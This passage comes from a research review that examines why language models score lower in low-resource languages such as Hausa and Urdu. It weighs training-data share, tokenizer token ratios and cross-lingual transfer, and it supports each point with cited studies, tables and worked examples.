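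A model's training mix can differ greatly from the web, because developers filter the text and choose how much of each language to use. More than half of all web pages are in languages other than English, but those languages made up only 7% of GPT-3's training words and 8% of Llama 3's training tokens. Developers can also give English a smaller share than it has on the web. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta et al., 2025), a large study of how multilingual models improve with size and data, used a training mix with 5% English and 1.4% each of languages such as Hindi and Swahili.

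### Share and quantity

A language's share of the training data does not show how much text in that language a model was trained on, because the amount also depends on the size of the training set, and training sets have grown. Languages other than English made up 7% of GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens, or roughly 21 billion tokens. For Llama 3.1, they made up 8% of 15 trillion, or about 1.2 trillion. The two shares are nearly equal, but Llama 3.1 was trained on almost sixty times as much non-English text.

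English's share of Common Crawl pages hardly changed between March 2025 (42.8%) and July 2026 (40.6%), so a change in the web's mix of languages cannot explain why Anthropic's Opus models closed almost three-quarters of their gap in Yoruba between February and November 2026. Anthropic may have used more Yoruba text, given it more weight or improved the later stages of training, but it has not published the figures that would show which of these it did.

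Quantity has a limit of its own, because only so much Urdu text exists. A developer can raise Urdu's share by having the model read the same text several times, but each pass teaches it less than the one before. Longpre and colleagues describe this with a formula. If a language has U different tokens and the model reads D tokens in total, where D is larger than U, the repeated text is worth

U × [1 + (1 − e^(−λ(D/U − 1))) / λ]

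tokens of fresh text. The constant λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With an invented λ of 0.5, reading a billion tokens four times is worth 2.55 billion fresh tokens, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 3 billion. An Urdu share of 2% that consists of ten passes over the same pages is therefore worth less than a 2% share of new text.

### How closely accuracy follows the amount of text

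*Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on teaching tasks in seven languages. The models had to identify the misconception behind a pupil's wrong answer in mathematics, choose suitable feedback, and tutor a weaker model playing a student. Microsoft's Azure translation service translated the English material into the other languages. The scores below are averages over these tasks and all six models.

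| Language | Share of Common Crawl, March 2025 | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 42.8% | 70.9% |
| Ukrainian | 0.62% | 67.8% |
| Arabic | 0.68% | 67.4% |
| Farsi | 0.74% | 66.2% |
| Hindi | 0.20% | 63.1% |
| Czech | 0.10% | 55.3% |
| Telugu | 0.02% | 49.7% |

Telugu has the least text and the lowest score. English has about 2,100 times as much text as Telugu, so on an ordinary graph the other six languages would overlap at the left, far from English. Researchers therefore plot shares on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step along the axis multiplies the amount of text by the same number.

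Scaling laws also give a theoretical reason to use this scale. These formulas predict a model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from its size and its training data. The part of the loss that depends on data is B/D^β, where D is the number of tokens and B and β are constants. The results in *ATLAS* imply a β of about 0.15, which means that ten times as much text cuts this part of the loss by about 29%, whether the increase is from 1 billion to 10 billion tokens or from 10 billion to 100 billion. Adding 1 billion tokens to 1 billion cuts it by 10%, while adding 1 billion to 100 billion makes almost no difference.

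In Gupta and colleagues' results, the same proportional increase in training text comes with a smaller gain in score for languages that already have more text. Ukrainian has 31 times as much text as Telugu and scores 18 points higher, while English has 69 times as much as Ukrainian but scores only 3 points higher.

The table's figure for the Czech share of training data may be wrong. The same row in the study lists 566 million Wikipedia articles, an obvious misprint. Gupta and colleagues also call Czech a medium-resource language and Hindi under-represented, which is odd if Czech has half as much text as Hindi. With the shares as printed, the rank correlation between text and score is 0.86, where 1 means that the two orders are identical and 0 that they are unrelated. If the decimal point is misplaced and the Czech share is 1.0%, the correlation drops to 0.50.

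Azime and colleagues measured the same relationship in 14 African languages. They divided GPT-4o's score in each language by its English score and compared the result with the amount of FineWeb2 text in that language. The rank correlation was 0.85 for sorting sentences by topic and 0.64 for translation. Swahili had the most text and the highest scores, Zulu and Hausa came next, and Wolof was among the weakest. With only 14 languages, the translation correlation has a rough 95% interval of about 0.2 to 0.9, and Azime and colleagues advise caution.

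The broadest comparison, *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (Chen and Jumelet, 2026), covers 101 languages. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word form, only one of which is grammatical. A model is right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. Chen and Jumelet sorted the languages by the number of tokens in Common Crawl and averaged the results of the largest model they tested from each of six open model families, such as Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5.

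| Tokens in Common Crawl | Languages | After pre-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| more than 100 billion | 7 | 97.9% | 94.5% |
| 1 billion to 100 billion | 38 | 93.9% | 89.9% |
| 10 million to 1 billion | 20 | 83.2% | 79.0% |
| 10 million or fewer | 36 | 65.3% | 62.5% |

Accuracy rises from each group to the next in all six families. It varies widely within the lowest group, which has a standard deviation of about 20 points and includes dead languages such as Gothic. The test measures grammar, and a model can choose the right verb ending in Hausa without being able to answer medical questions in Hausa.

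The last column suggests a second way the training data could favour English. Post-training, which teaches a model to follow requests, relies mainly on examples in high-resource languages. It lowered scores by 3 to 4 points in every group, but that loss was about 7% of the models' earlier margin over guessing in the best-resourced languages and 18% in the least-resourced ones. A language's share of the pre-training text therefore does not account for all of its disadvantage.

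### What else changes with the amount of text

Languages with little text online often differ from English in other ways too, so a correlation between training-data share and accuracy can't show which difference causes the lower accuracy. *Bridging the Gap* (Alhanai, Kasumovic and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered 94.4% of reading-comprehension questions correctly in Afrikaans and 38.3% in Bambara, a language of Mali. Afrikaans probably has more training text than any of the other ten African languages in the study. It is also a Germanic language, like English, so a model can reuse more of what it learned from English.

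Script can have a similar effect. In tests by Azime and colleagues, Gemini 2.0 sorted Amharic sentences by topic almost as well as English ones but did much worse when translating into Amharic. The researchers suspect that the model splits Amharic's unusual script into too many tokens, which would be a separate cause from a shortage of training text.

Token counts also don't measure quality. An article by BBC Hausa and a badly machine-translated advertisement may contribute the same number of tokens, but a model will learn better Hausa from the article. If low-resource languages have a higher proportion of bad text, that may explain part of the lower accuracy that seems to come from a lack of text.

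Machine-translated tests can make a model's accuracy appear to follow training share even if the model understands every language equally well. Translation systems also learn from text, so they tend to produce their worst translations in the languages with the least text. Gupta and colleagues found their translated questions harder to follow than the English originals, and they accept that they cannot attribute the gap with English to the models alone. But they can compare models within one language, because all the models saw the same translation. Most of the shortfall in Telugu came from two models, Command-A and Mistral Large, whose developers don't list Telugu as a supported language. Faulty translation would have lowered the other models' scores as well.

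### Experiments that change the training text

Researchers can separate the effect of training text from these other differences by training similar models on different mixes of languages. Longpre and colleagues ran 774 such training experiments with models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters, some trained on one language, some on two and some on many. They measured loss on held-out text, which shows how well the models predict a language but not how many questions they answer correctly.

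Models trained on a single language improved at nearly the same rate in English, French, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili as the researchers added parameters and data. Improvement in Hindi and Swahili levelled off when text ran short and the researchers had to train the models on the same text many times. This is good evidence for the training-data explanation, because it suggests that Swahili is not inherently much harder for a model to learn than English.

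In models trained on several languages, the amount of text in the tested language explained only part of the variation in loss. Longpre and colleagues fitted their scaling law with different kinds of data and used R² to measure how well it predicted the loss. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average loss, and negative for worse ones.

| Data included in the formula | R², all runs | R², largest models | R², new language mixes |
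|---|---|---|---|
| The tested language only | 0.70 | −0.75 | 0.64 |
| Plus all other languages together | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.66 |
| Plus separate terms for three other languages | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

For the largest models, a formula that accounts only for the Swahili text predicts Swahili loss less accurately than guessing the average. Knowing which other languages are in a new training mix helps predict its result.

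To measure how much one language helps another, the researchers compared a model trained on the target language alone with a model trained half on the target and half on a second language. The first model was trained on 42 billion tokens. If the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens to reach the same loss, 42 billion of them are in the target language, so the second language has neither helped nor hurt and the transfer score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the mixed model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. The researchers measured 80 pairs of languages directly and estimated the rest from other training results.

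English was among the five most helpful languages for 19 of 30 target languages, more than any other language. French was among the five for 16 and Spanish for 13. Pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs that don't. Both averages are negative, so sharing a model with another language usually hurt performance, but it did less harm when the two languages had letters and word fragments in common.

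Urdu had clearly negative scores with every other language considered, including Hindi, one of the study's main languages. The similarity between spoken Hindi and Urdu apparently did not produce a net benefit across their two scripts. Repeated training text may have affected this result. The 2.7 billion words of Urdu in *FineWeb2* are far fewer than 42 billion tokens, and if the study's Urdu text was similarly limited, the models must have been trained on it several times.

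The cost of sharing a model is known as the "curse of multilinguality". A model has a limited number of parameters, and every language added to the training mix competes for them. Longpre and colleagues model the loss in one language as

L = L∞ + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^(−0.04) / D^β

where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters, D the number of tokens in that language and L∞ the loss that no amount of training can remove. When a developer goes from K languages to four times as many, the second term rises by about 16%, because more languages share the same parameters. The third falls by about 5%, because the languages help one another and each needs less text of its own.

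The developer needs a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or about 3.8 times as much computation, to add the extra languages without making any existing one worse. Each language then needs 32% less text than before. The calculation assumes equal amounts of text in every language, which no web-based training set has. Still, it suggests that small models tend to have larger gaps between languages than big ones from the same developer because more parameters reduce the competition among languages.

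Most teams that want a better Urdu or Hausa model can't afford to train one from scratch, so they continue training an existing model. *ATLAS* supports that choice. Models that started from a multilingual model did better at first, and models trained from scratch overtook them only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. *FineWeb2* contains far fewer Urdu tokens than that.

Published scores for adapted models are less encouraging, but they rarely include a fair comparison with the model before adaptation. Alif, a model adapted for Urdu, did far worse on *UrduMMLU* than the general-purpose Qwen3-8B. Lugha-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model adapted for African languages, averaged 21.0% across 14 of them in results compiled by Azime and colleagues, against 39.6% for the similarly sized Gemma 2. But Lugha-Llama also scored 22.4% on an English reading test with four options,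 below the 25% expected from guessing. It evidently had trouble with the test format, so its scores are weak evidence about the value of the African text.

### Fine-tuning with a few hundred questions

Alhanai and colleagues provide the before-and-after comparison for 11 African languages, not including Hausa. They made more than 400 fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 70B. Fine-tuning is further training on a small set of examples. Each version was fine-tuned on questions and answers in one language. These came either from a test of college medicine or from Winogrande, a test in which the model works out which of two people or things a sentence refers to. The table gives the average gain, in percentage points, for models tested in the language of their fine-tuning examples.

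| Test | After medical examples | After Winogrande examples |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 17.4 | 1.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 9.4 | 6.4 |
| Virology | 3.5 | 2.6 |
| Winogrande | 1.2 | 2.7 |

The average over all eight combinations is 5.6 points. When the researchers tested a model in a different African language from the one they had trained it in, it still gained 2.9 points on average.

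The largest gain, 17.4 points, would take Llama's average in clinical knowledge from 40.6% to 58%, still well below the 82.3% it scored in English before any fine-tuning. That is a large improvement from about 200 medical questions, which are far too little text to teach a model Shona or Igbo. The questions more likely taught the model how to answer this type of question in a language it already partly knew, which would also explain why they helped much more with clinical knowledge than with Winogrande.

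The choice of examples mattered more than their number. GPT-4o rated how useful each example would be for a particular test, and models trained on the top third scored 5.4 points higher on average than models trained on the bottom third. Doubling the number of examples from 33 to 66 added 2.3 points. Because the ratings were for usefulness, the 5.4-point gap does not measure how well written the examples were.

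Another comparison in the same study is more relevant to training data. Aya 101, a model built for 101 languages, averaged 58.4% in reading comprehension over the 11 African languages, while Llama 3 70B averaged 41.2% before fine-tuning. In English, Aya scored 79.4% and Llama 94.6%. Broader language coverage seems to have helped with reading in the African languages, but not with clinical knowledge, where Aya averaged 36.1% and Llama 40.6%. The models differ in much more than their training data, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

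### Languages that do better than English

In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages to equal degrees*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) found that English often does not beat other languages in accuracy. If accuracy simply followed training share, English would win every comparison. They gave GPT-4o, Grok-3 and DeepSeek-V3 short scenarios in 12 languages, each with a yes-or-no question. For example, the models read "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and were asked whether Mary deceived Lucy. Native-speaker linguists adapted the English items, and 40 people per language took the same test. The table adds Common Crawl shares for eight of the languages.

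| Language | Share of pages | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 42.1% | 82% | 91% | 75% | 94% |
| Russian | 6.5% | 81% | 91% | 90% | 97% |
| German | 5.7% | 87% | 82% | 88% | 94% |
| Japanese | 5.6% | 59% | 59% | 51% | 98% |
| Chinese | 5.6% | 89% | 86% | 73% | 97% |
| Spanish | 4.4% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 95% |
| Turkish | 1.3% | 78% | 85% | 88% | 96% |
| Arabic | 0.7% | 77% | 79% | 74% | 95% |

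English ranked sixth of the 12 languages for GPT-4o and eighth for DeepSeek-V3. GPT-4o scored 92% in Catalan, a language with far less text than English. Japanese came last for all three models, although it has more web pages than Spanish. DeepSeek-V3 did no better in Japanese than a coin toss.

The test has only 40 scenarios, so GPT-4o's 12-point deficit in English relative to Spanish amounts to about five of them. Because the scenarios have a similar structure, a small change in how a language expresses "was deceived by" could affect many items at once. Each model answered every question 120 times, which measures its consistency but adds no new questions. The models also had to answer in a single word, and all three are older than the leading models of late 2026.

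Moskvina and colleagues give weak evidence for their conclusions that similarity to Spanish helps and that languages in non-Latin scripts need more data. They chose Spanish as the reference after seeing that it scored highest, which made them more likely to find a link between similarity and accuracy. They measured a language's size by its number of speakers, which is a poor guide to how much text it has, so they did not test the effect of training data. Their analysis also uses five language-level terms to explain differences among 12 languages, so many other combinations of causes would fit equally well.

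An earlier study, *One ruler to measure them all* (2025), reached a similar result with very long texts. Kim, Russell and colleagues hid sentences containing numbers inside a book and asked models to find them, in 26 languages. With texts of 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, six models averaged 88% in Polish, 83.9% in English, which ranked sixth, and 62.1% in Chinese, which ranked fourth from the bottom.

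One model may account for much of Polish's lead. At 128,000 tokens, OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 92% in Polish and 67% in English. A 25-point difference in one of six models moves the average by about 4 points, which is the entire gap between the two languages. The prompt allowed for the text containing no such number, and o3-mini-high was especially prone to reply that there was none. The test also used a different book for each language, so the texts were not parallel. Finding a number takes little knowledge of a language, and a high score in Polish doesn't mean these models know more history or medicine in Polish.

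The poor result in Chinese is harder to dismiss, because Alibaba trained its Qwen models, two of the six tested, with a particular focus on English and Chinese. Kim and colleagues have no explanation for the low average. The results for low-resource languages, though, fit the training-data explanation well. All four in the test, Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil, finished in the bottom six. The gap between the five languages with the most Wikipedia articles and the five with the fewest grew from 11 points at 8,000 tokens to 34 at 128,000. Kim and colleagues suspect that developers use little low-resource text when they train models to handle long documents.

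These results, together with the diminishing returns in the other studies, suggest that the amount of text matters most for languages that have little of it. Spanish has about a tenth as many web pages as English, but that is still enough for a model to learn the language well, so differences in script, grammar or the test itself can determine which language scores higher. Urdu has about 0.1% of the documents in *FineWeb2*, so a shortage of text remains a likely cause of errors in Urdu.

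### Models with undisclosed training data

For the most widely used models, nobody outside the companies can check this explanation directly. In *Mining Large Language Models for Low-Resource Language Data*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) asked GPT-4o Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to write texts in Hausa and in Fongbe, a language of Benin with about 2 million speakers and very little text online. A language-detection program recognised all of GPT-4o Mini's Hausa texts as Hausa, but only 53% of its Fongbe texts as Fongbe. GPT-4o Mini produced about six times as many usable words per request as Gemini in Hausa, and 41 times as many in Fongbe.

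Adjovi and colleagues think differences in training data are the most plausible cause of both results. But they call the hypothesis "untestable with current information", because neither OpenAI nor Google discloses how much of each language its models trained on. The difference between the two models could also come from the limit of 1,024 tokens that the researchers set for each reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash normally reasons before it answers, and if that reasoning counted towards the limit, it would often have left little room for the answer. This would fit Gemini's average reply of 32 words in Hausa and 18 in Fongbe.

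Adjovi and colleagues suggest repeating the work on open models with documented training data. However, developers often release an open model's parameters without its training data. Chen and Jumelet found no released training data for any of the six model families they tested, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and had to use Common Crawl counts instead. A low score in a language with few web pages is consistent with a shortage of training text, but it does not show how much text in that language the models were trained on.

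## Testing the explanation from how text is split into tokens

Few developers disclose their training data, but many publish their tokenizers, so anyone can count how many tokens a text needs in each language. Hausa and Urdu need more tokens than English on every tokenizer that researchers have measured. This makes models more expensive to use in those languages and may also make them less accurate. It is hard to prove that the extra tokens reduce accuracy, because languages that need many tokens usually have little training text as well.

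### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

Most current models use byte-pair encoding. Computers store text as bytes, and the method starts with one token for each of the 256 possible bytes. A program then finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large sample of text and adds a new token that joins the two. It repeats this step until the vocabulary reaches a size the developer chose, such as 200,019 tokens for GPT-4o.

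Suppose an invented sample contains "water" 50 times, "later" 30 times, "her" 20 times and "at" 10 times. It also contains the Hausa word for water, *ruwa*, 4 times and the Urdu word, پانی, twice. If there is room for six new tokens, the program makes these merges:

| Step | Most frequent pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + r | 100 | er |
| 2 | a + t | 90 | at |
| 3 | at + er | 80 | ater |
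| 4 | w + ater | 50 | water |
| 5 | l + ater | 30 | later |
| 6 | h + er | 20 | her |

Every English word is now a single token. *Ruwa* is still four tokens, one per letter, because none of its pairs was common enough to merge. پانی also has four letters, but it is eight tokens because an Urdu letter takes up two bytes and a plain Latin letter takes up one. *Ruwa* would need three more merges to become one token, while پانی would need seven.

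The tokenizer applies the same merges, in the same order, to any text it receives later. A bigger vocabulary would have room for more Hausa and Urdu, but at a fixed size, adding tokens for one language leaves less room for others. Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's*, measured this trade-off on a tokenizer with the same vocabulary size as GPT-4o's. They tripled the sample text for the 44 languages in which their tokenizer still needed more tokens than GPT-4o's. It then needed fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 33 more languages, but lost its lead in 8 others, including Greek and Korean, and needed almost 2% more tokens for English.

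### One sentence in three languages

| Language | Sentence | Bytes | Expected tokens, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | The water is cold. | 18 | 5 |
| Hausa | Ruwan yana da sanyi. | 20 | 7 |
| Urdu | پانی ٹھنڈا ہے۔ | 26 | 8 |

The byte counts are exact and equal the number of tokens each sentence would need without any merges. The Urdu sentence has the fewest characters but the most bytes. The last column is an estimate from published averages for GPT-4o's tokenizer, and short everyday sentences often need fewer tokens than those averages would predict.

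The averages come from FLORES-200, a collection of about 2,000 professionally translated sentences. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam) reports that the average English sentence takes 26.1 tokens on GPT-4o's tokenizer and its Urdu translation takes about 43. Urdu's token ratio, the number of tokens a text needs in Urdu divided by the number its English equivalent needs, is therefore 1.66. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) reports 1.645 tokens per word for Hausa and 1.218 for English, or 1.35 times as many per word.

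Somide treats that figure as a measure of how many more tokens a text needs in Hausa than in English, but it equals the token ratio only if both versions have the same number of words. If the Hausa version has 10% more words, the token ratio is 1.49. The equivalent figure for Zulu overstates the token ratio, because a single Zulu word often expresses what takes several words in English.

### Token ratios since 2023

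Token ratios first attracted wide attention in 2023, when *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov, La Malfa and colleagues, 2023) found that one language could need up to 15 times as many tokens as another for the same text. On GPT-4's tokenizer, the ratio was about 1.6 for Italian and 2.6 for Bulgarian. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (Ahia, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) showed that these differences lead to unequal bills, since companies charge by the token.

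Ratios have fallen since then, especially for Urdu. Four tokenizers appear in both of the 2026 studies:

| Tokenizer | Vocabulary | Hausa, tokens per word relative to English | Urdu, token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100,277 | 1.74 | 4.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 128,815 | 1.69 | 2.37 |
| Mistral Nemo | 131,072 | 1.65 | 1.76 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 200,019 | 1.35 | 1.66 |

Hausa does fairly well even on the oldest of these tokenizers, because it shares letter combinations that the tokenizer learned from English and other languages in Latin script. Urdu depends on combinations learned from Urdu itself and from languages in related scripts, such as Arabic and Persian.

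Comparing the same Urdu text in two scripts isolates the effect of script. Native speakers had rewritten almost 10,000 pieces of Urdu Wikipedia text in Latin letters, and Arimbur and colleagues counted the tokens in both versions. The Latin version needed 48% as many tokens as the original on GPT-4's tokenizer, but 10% more than the original on GPT-4o's. Urdu's script was therefore a serious handicap only on the older tokenizer.

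A tokenizer that covers one language does not necessarily cover a closely related language written in a different script. Sarvam-1, a model built for Indian languages, has a token ratio of 1.14 for Hindi and 7.41 for Urdu. Hausa written in ajami, its Arabic-based script, might also have a high ratio. Somide lists a ratio of about 8 in a table of advice, but notes in the appendix that no suitable text was available and the ratio was not measured.

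### Cost and context

Arimbur and colleagues estimate the monthly cost of a customer-support chatbot that handles 100,000 chats a month, each with 800 tokens of input and 400 of output in English. At November 2026 prices, GPT-4o would cost about $600 in English and $1,000 in Urdu, while DeepSeek's cheaper Flash model would cost $72 and $171. The choice of model therefore affects the cost more than the language does, even though DeepSeek's tokenizer is less efficient than GPT-4o's in Urdu. The Urdu figures assume that the whole conversation is in Urdu. Fixed instructions in English would cost the same in both cases and narrow the difference between the languages.

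A high token ratio also reduces how much text fits into a model's context window, the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. The window holds 60% as much Urdu as English at a ratio of 1.66, and 23% as much at GPT-4's ratio of 4.36. Replies take longer too, because a model generates them one token at a time.

A high ratio also makes limits on reply length stricter. At a ratio of 1.66, 32 tokens of Urdu hold about as much content as 19 tokens of English, so a 32-token limit like the one in *HealMed* would cut off more replies in Urdu than in English.

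Training also costs more when a language needs more tokens. Doubling the tokens probably only about doubles the cost, because developers normally cut training text into pieces of a fixed length, so the extra tokens produce more pieces of the same length. Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) suggest a larger increase in *The Token Tax*. In what they call a thought exercise, doubling the tokens quadruples the training cost, because one part of the computation grows with the square of the text's length.

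### The correlation with accuracy

There are reasons to expect a direct effect on accuracy. Half of an Urdu letter means nothing, so a model has to combine several tokens to form a usable word. If a developer sets each language's share of the training data by number of tokens, a language with a high ratio also gets less text.

Lundin and colleagues looked for this effect in 16 African languages and five subjects from AfriMMLU, the general-knowledge part of IrokoBench. For each subject and each of ten models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, they fitted a straight line that predicts accuracy in a language from the language's number of tokens per word.

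All 50 lines slope downwards, so accuracy fell as tokens per word rose. The drop for each additional token per word ranged from 0.2 points for DeepSeek R1 on global facts to 18.5 points for Llama 3.1 405B on microeconomics. Twenty-four of the slopes are statistically significant on their own, and 12 remain so after a correction for running 50 tests.

The 50 results are not independent because they use the same few languages. If models are weak in Wolof and Wolof also needs many tokens, that one language pulls down every fitted line. The published statistics are also consistent with 17 data points per line, not 16. If the extra point is English, which has few tokens per word and high accuracy, it would make all the slopes steeper.

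Somide found no such relationship for GPT-4o. Across 15 African languages, the correlation between relative tokens per word and average accuracy on three tests was 0.04. The AfriMMLU accuracies for five of these languages show why.

| Language | Tokens per word | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Hausa | 1.65 | 67.8% |
| Wolof | 1.85 | 34.8% |
| Swahili | 1.87 | 76.8% |
| Zulu | 2.75 | 68.0% |
| Amharic | 8.97 | 56.8% |

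Wolof and Swahili split into almost the same number of tokens per word, but their scores are 42 points apart. Hausa and Zulu have the same accuracy despite very different token counts. With so few languages, a moderate effect could go undetected. Amharic, which has its own script, also strongly influences the correlation. The two studies disagree about Amharic. Lundin and colleagues describe its number of tokens per word as intermediate, while Somide measured more than three times as many as in Zulu.

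### Why correlation cannot settle the question

Even a strong correlation between token counts and scores would not show that tokenization lowers accuracy, because a shortage of training text could cause both. If a developer collects little Hausa text, the tokenizer learns few Hausa merges, which raises the token count, and the model learns little Hausa, which lowers the score. The amount of data alone can predict scores closely. In *M-GATE*, translation quality had a correlation of 0.86 with the logarithm of a language's share of Common Crawl. Lundin and colleagues accept that their design cannot separate the effect of tokenization from the effect of scarce data.

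In *TokLens*, Chiu (2026) found that models score higher on MMLU-ProX in languages where the tokenizer keeps more words as single tokens. In English, however, no measure of the tokenizer predicted a model's scores after Chiu controlled for model size. This pattern would appear if efficient tokenization helped in other languages, or if the measure only reflected how much training text each language had. Chiu calls the evidence correlational and partly confounded with training data.

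Comparing different models in one language is also inconclusive, but it shows that a model can do well despite a high ratio. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, whose tokenizer has an Urdu ratio of 2.37, beat Gemma-4-31B in 25 of 26 subjects on *UrduMMLU* and did about as well overall as GPT-5.4.

### Changing only the tokenizer

A fair test is to train several models on the same text with different tokenizers. *No Single Tokenizer Feature Reliably Predicts Downstream Language Model Performance* (Lopardo, Salim and colleagues, 2026) pools 159 models from three sets of such experiments, two of which include languages other than English.

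The first has 14 models with about a billion parameters each, trained on English, Turkish, Chinese, Italian and Farsi, which shares most of its letters with Urdu. Each model uses a different existing tokenizer. Within a language, the best and worst models were 3.4 to 8.0 points apart in average accuracy. Part of that gap may come from model size rather than tokenization, because a larger vocabulary adds parameters and the models range from 1.3 to 2.3 billion parameters in total.

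Lopardo and colleagues trained the second set themselves, using smaller models. They trained each model on a single language (English, Thai, Urdu, Amharic or Vietnamese), with a vocabulary of 8,192 to 114,688 tokens, and adjusted the amount of text for the number of bytes each language needs. Urdu text was so scarce that they trained the larger Urdu models on the same text three or four times. Among models of the same size, average accuracy varied by 1.7 to 3.8 points, depending on the language.

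The tokenizer affects accuracy, but token counts don't reliably predict how. The researchers tried 29 measures of tokenizer quality, including several of how compactly a tokenizer represents text. None consistently predicted which models would do better across tests, languages and sets of models. Almost every measure was associated with higher accuracy on some tests and lower accuracy on others.

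These models are far weaker than the ones people use, and many did little better than guessing on some tests, so a bad tokenizer could lower those scores only slightly. The differences are also between the best and worst tokenizers within one language. A tokenizer that lowered accuracy by 4 points in both English and Urdu would not change the gap between the two languages.

### How much of the gap tokenization can explain

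Lundin and colleagues' slopes for GPT-4o imply that accuracy falls by an average of 10.8 points for each additional token per word. Hausa needs 0.43 more tokens per word than English, so tokenization would account for about 4.6 points even if the whole correlation were causal. GPT-4o scored 88.6% on AfriMMLU in English in their tests and 67.8% in Hausa in the results that Somide used, so tokenization would explain a little over a fifth of the roughly 21-point gap. The true share is probably lower, since some of the correlation must come from scarce data. But this estimate is rough. The slopes are imprecise, and the same calculation wrongly predicts that Zulu should score 12 points below Hausa.

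Older results also suggest that other causes matter more than tokenization. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini use the same tokenizer, but the science gap in Hausa was 19 points for GPT-4o and 35 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-4 needed more than four times as many tokens in Urdu as in English, yet Dey and colleagues found that it sorted sentences by topic equally well in both languages.

Tokenization can plausibly explain a few points of the gap in Hausa or Urdu. That is a small part of the 20- to 60-point gaps common in 2024, but it could be most of a 5-point gap in a strong current model. No published experiment has changed only the tokenizer in such a model. The tokenizer from Arimbur and colleagues would be a good candidate for this test, since at GPT-4o's vocabulary size it needs 21% fewer tokens in Urdu and 6% fewer in English. They have not yet evaluated a model trained with it.

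## Testing the explanation from the model's internal representations

A third explanation for the language gap is incomplete cross-lingual transfer, meaning that models can't use everything they learned from English to answer questions in Hausa. If they could, a shortage of Hausa text would matter much less. A model may have learned a fact but fail to retrieve it when asked in Hausa, or it may retrieve the fact but fail to express it in Hausa. Researchers have found both kinds of failure in small and medium-sized open models. Transfer seems to work much better in the strongest models, but few people outside the companies that make them can examine their internal representations to see why.

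### Reading the layers of a model

A language model turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. It then adds to these numbers in a series of steps called layers, each based partly on the earlier tokens. The largest version of Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 numbers.

The model has a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. After the last layer, it multiplies each number in the vector by the corresponding number in a token's row and adds up the results to get that token's score. It then converts all the scores into probabilities for the next token. Vectors have the same length in every layer, so researchers can do this calculation on a vector from a middle layer, as if processing had ended there. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced this technique, called the logit lens, in 2020.

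Suppose a model's vectors have three numbers each, and its two output tokens are "flower", with the row (1, 0.2, 0), and its Chinese equivalent 花, with the row (0.2, 1, 0).

| Layer | Vector | Score, "flower" | Score, 花 | Probability, "flower" | Probability, 花 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | (3, 1, 9) | 3.2 | 1.6 | 83% | 17% |
| Last | (1, 3, 0) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 17% | 83% |

The score of 3.2 is 3 × 1 + 1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0. A token's probability is e raised to its score, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's score. Under the logit lens, English is more probable at the middle layer and Chinese is more probable at the last layer. The 9 doesn't affect either score, so the logit lens can't reveal it, although later layers could still use it.

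Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, found much the same sequence in Llama 2, whose mostly English training text was only 0.13% Chinese. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so they could read off both probabilities directly. One prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, followed by the French word "fleur" and a space for the answer. It contained no English. In the 80-layer model, the results fell into three phases:

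| Layers | Most probable tokens |
|---|---|
| 1–40 | none stands out |
| 41–70 | the English word, such as "flower" |
| 71–80 | the Chinese word, such as 花 |

The same phases appeared in the smaller Llama 2 models and with prompts that called for German, French or Russian. English usually came first even when the model only had to repeat a word.

Wendler and colleagues propose that Llama 2's middle layers work with concepts, and that each concept lies closer to its English word than to its Chinese one because the model has read so much English. They argue that the model does not translate the question into English, answer it and translate the answer back, because the middle-layer vectors contain much more than an English word. On their measure of how closely a vector lines up with the output tokens, the middle layers reached only about 20% of the level of an actual token, so most of what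 those vectors held was like the 9 in the example.

### English, or concepts that lie near English

In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) used a broader test than single words. They had four open models write whole sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and checked whether the logit lens had shown each word's English equivalent in an earlier layer. In Mandarin, this happened for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, which Google trained mainly on English, and for 41% in Aya-23-35B, which covers 23 languages. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Aya and Llama 3.1, small grammatical words such as the French "du" mostly did not.

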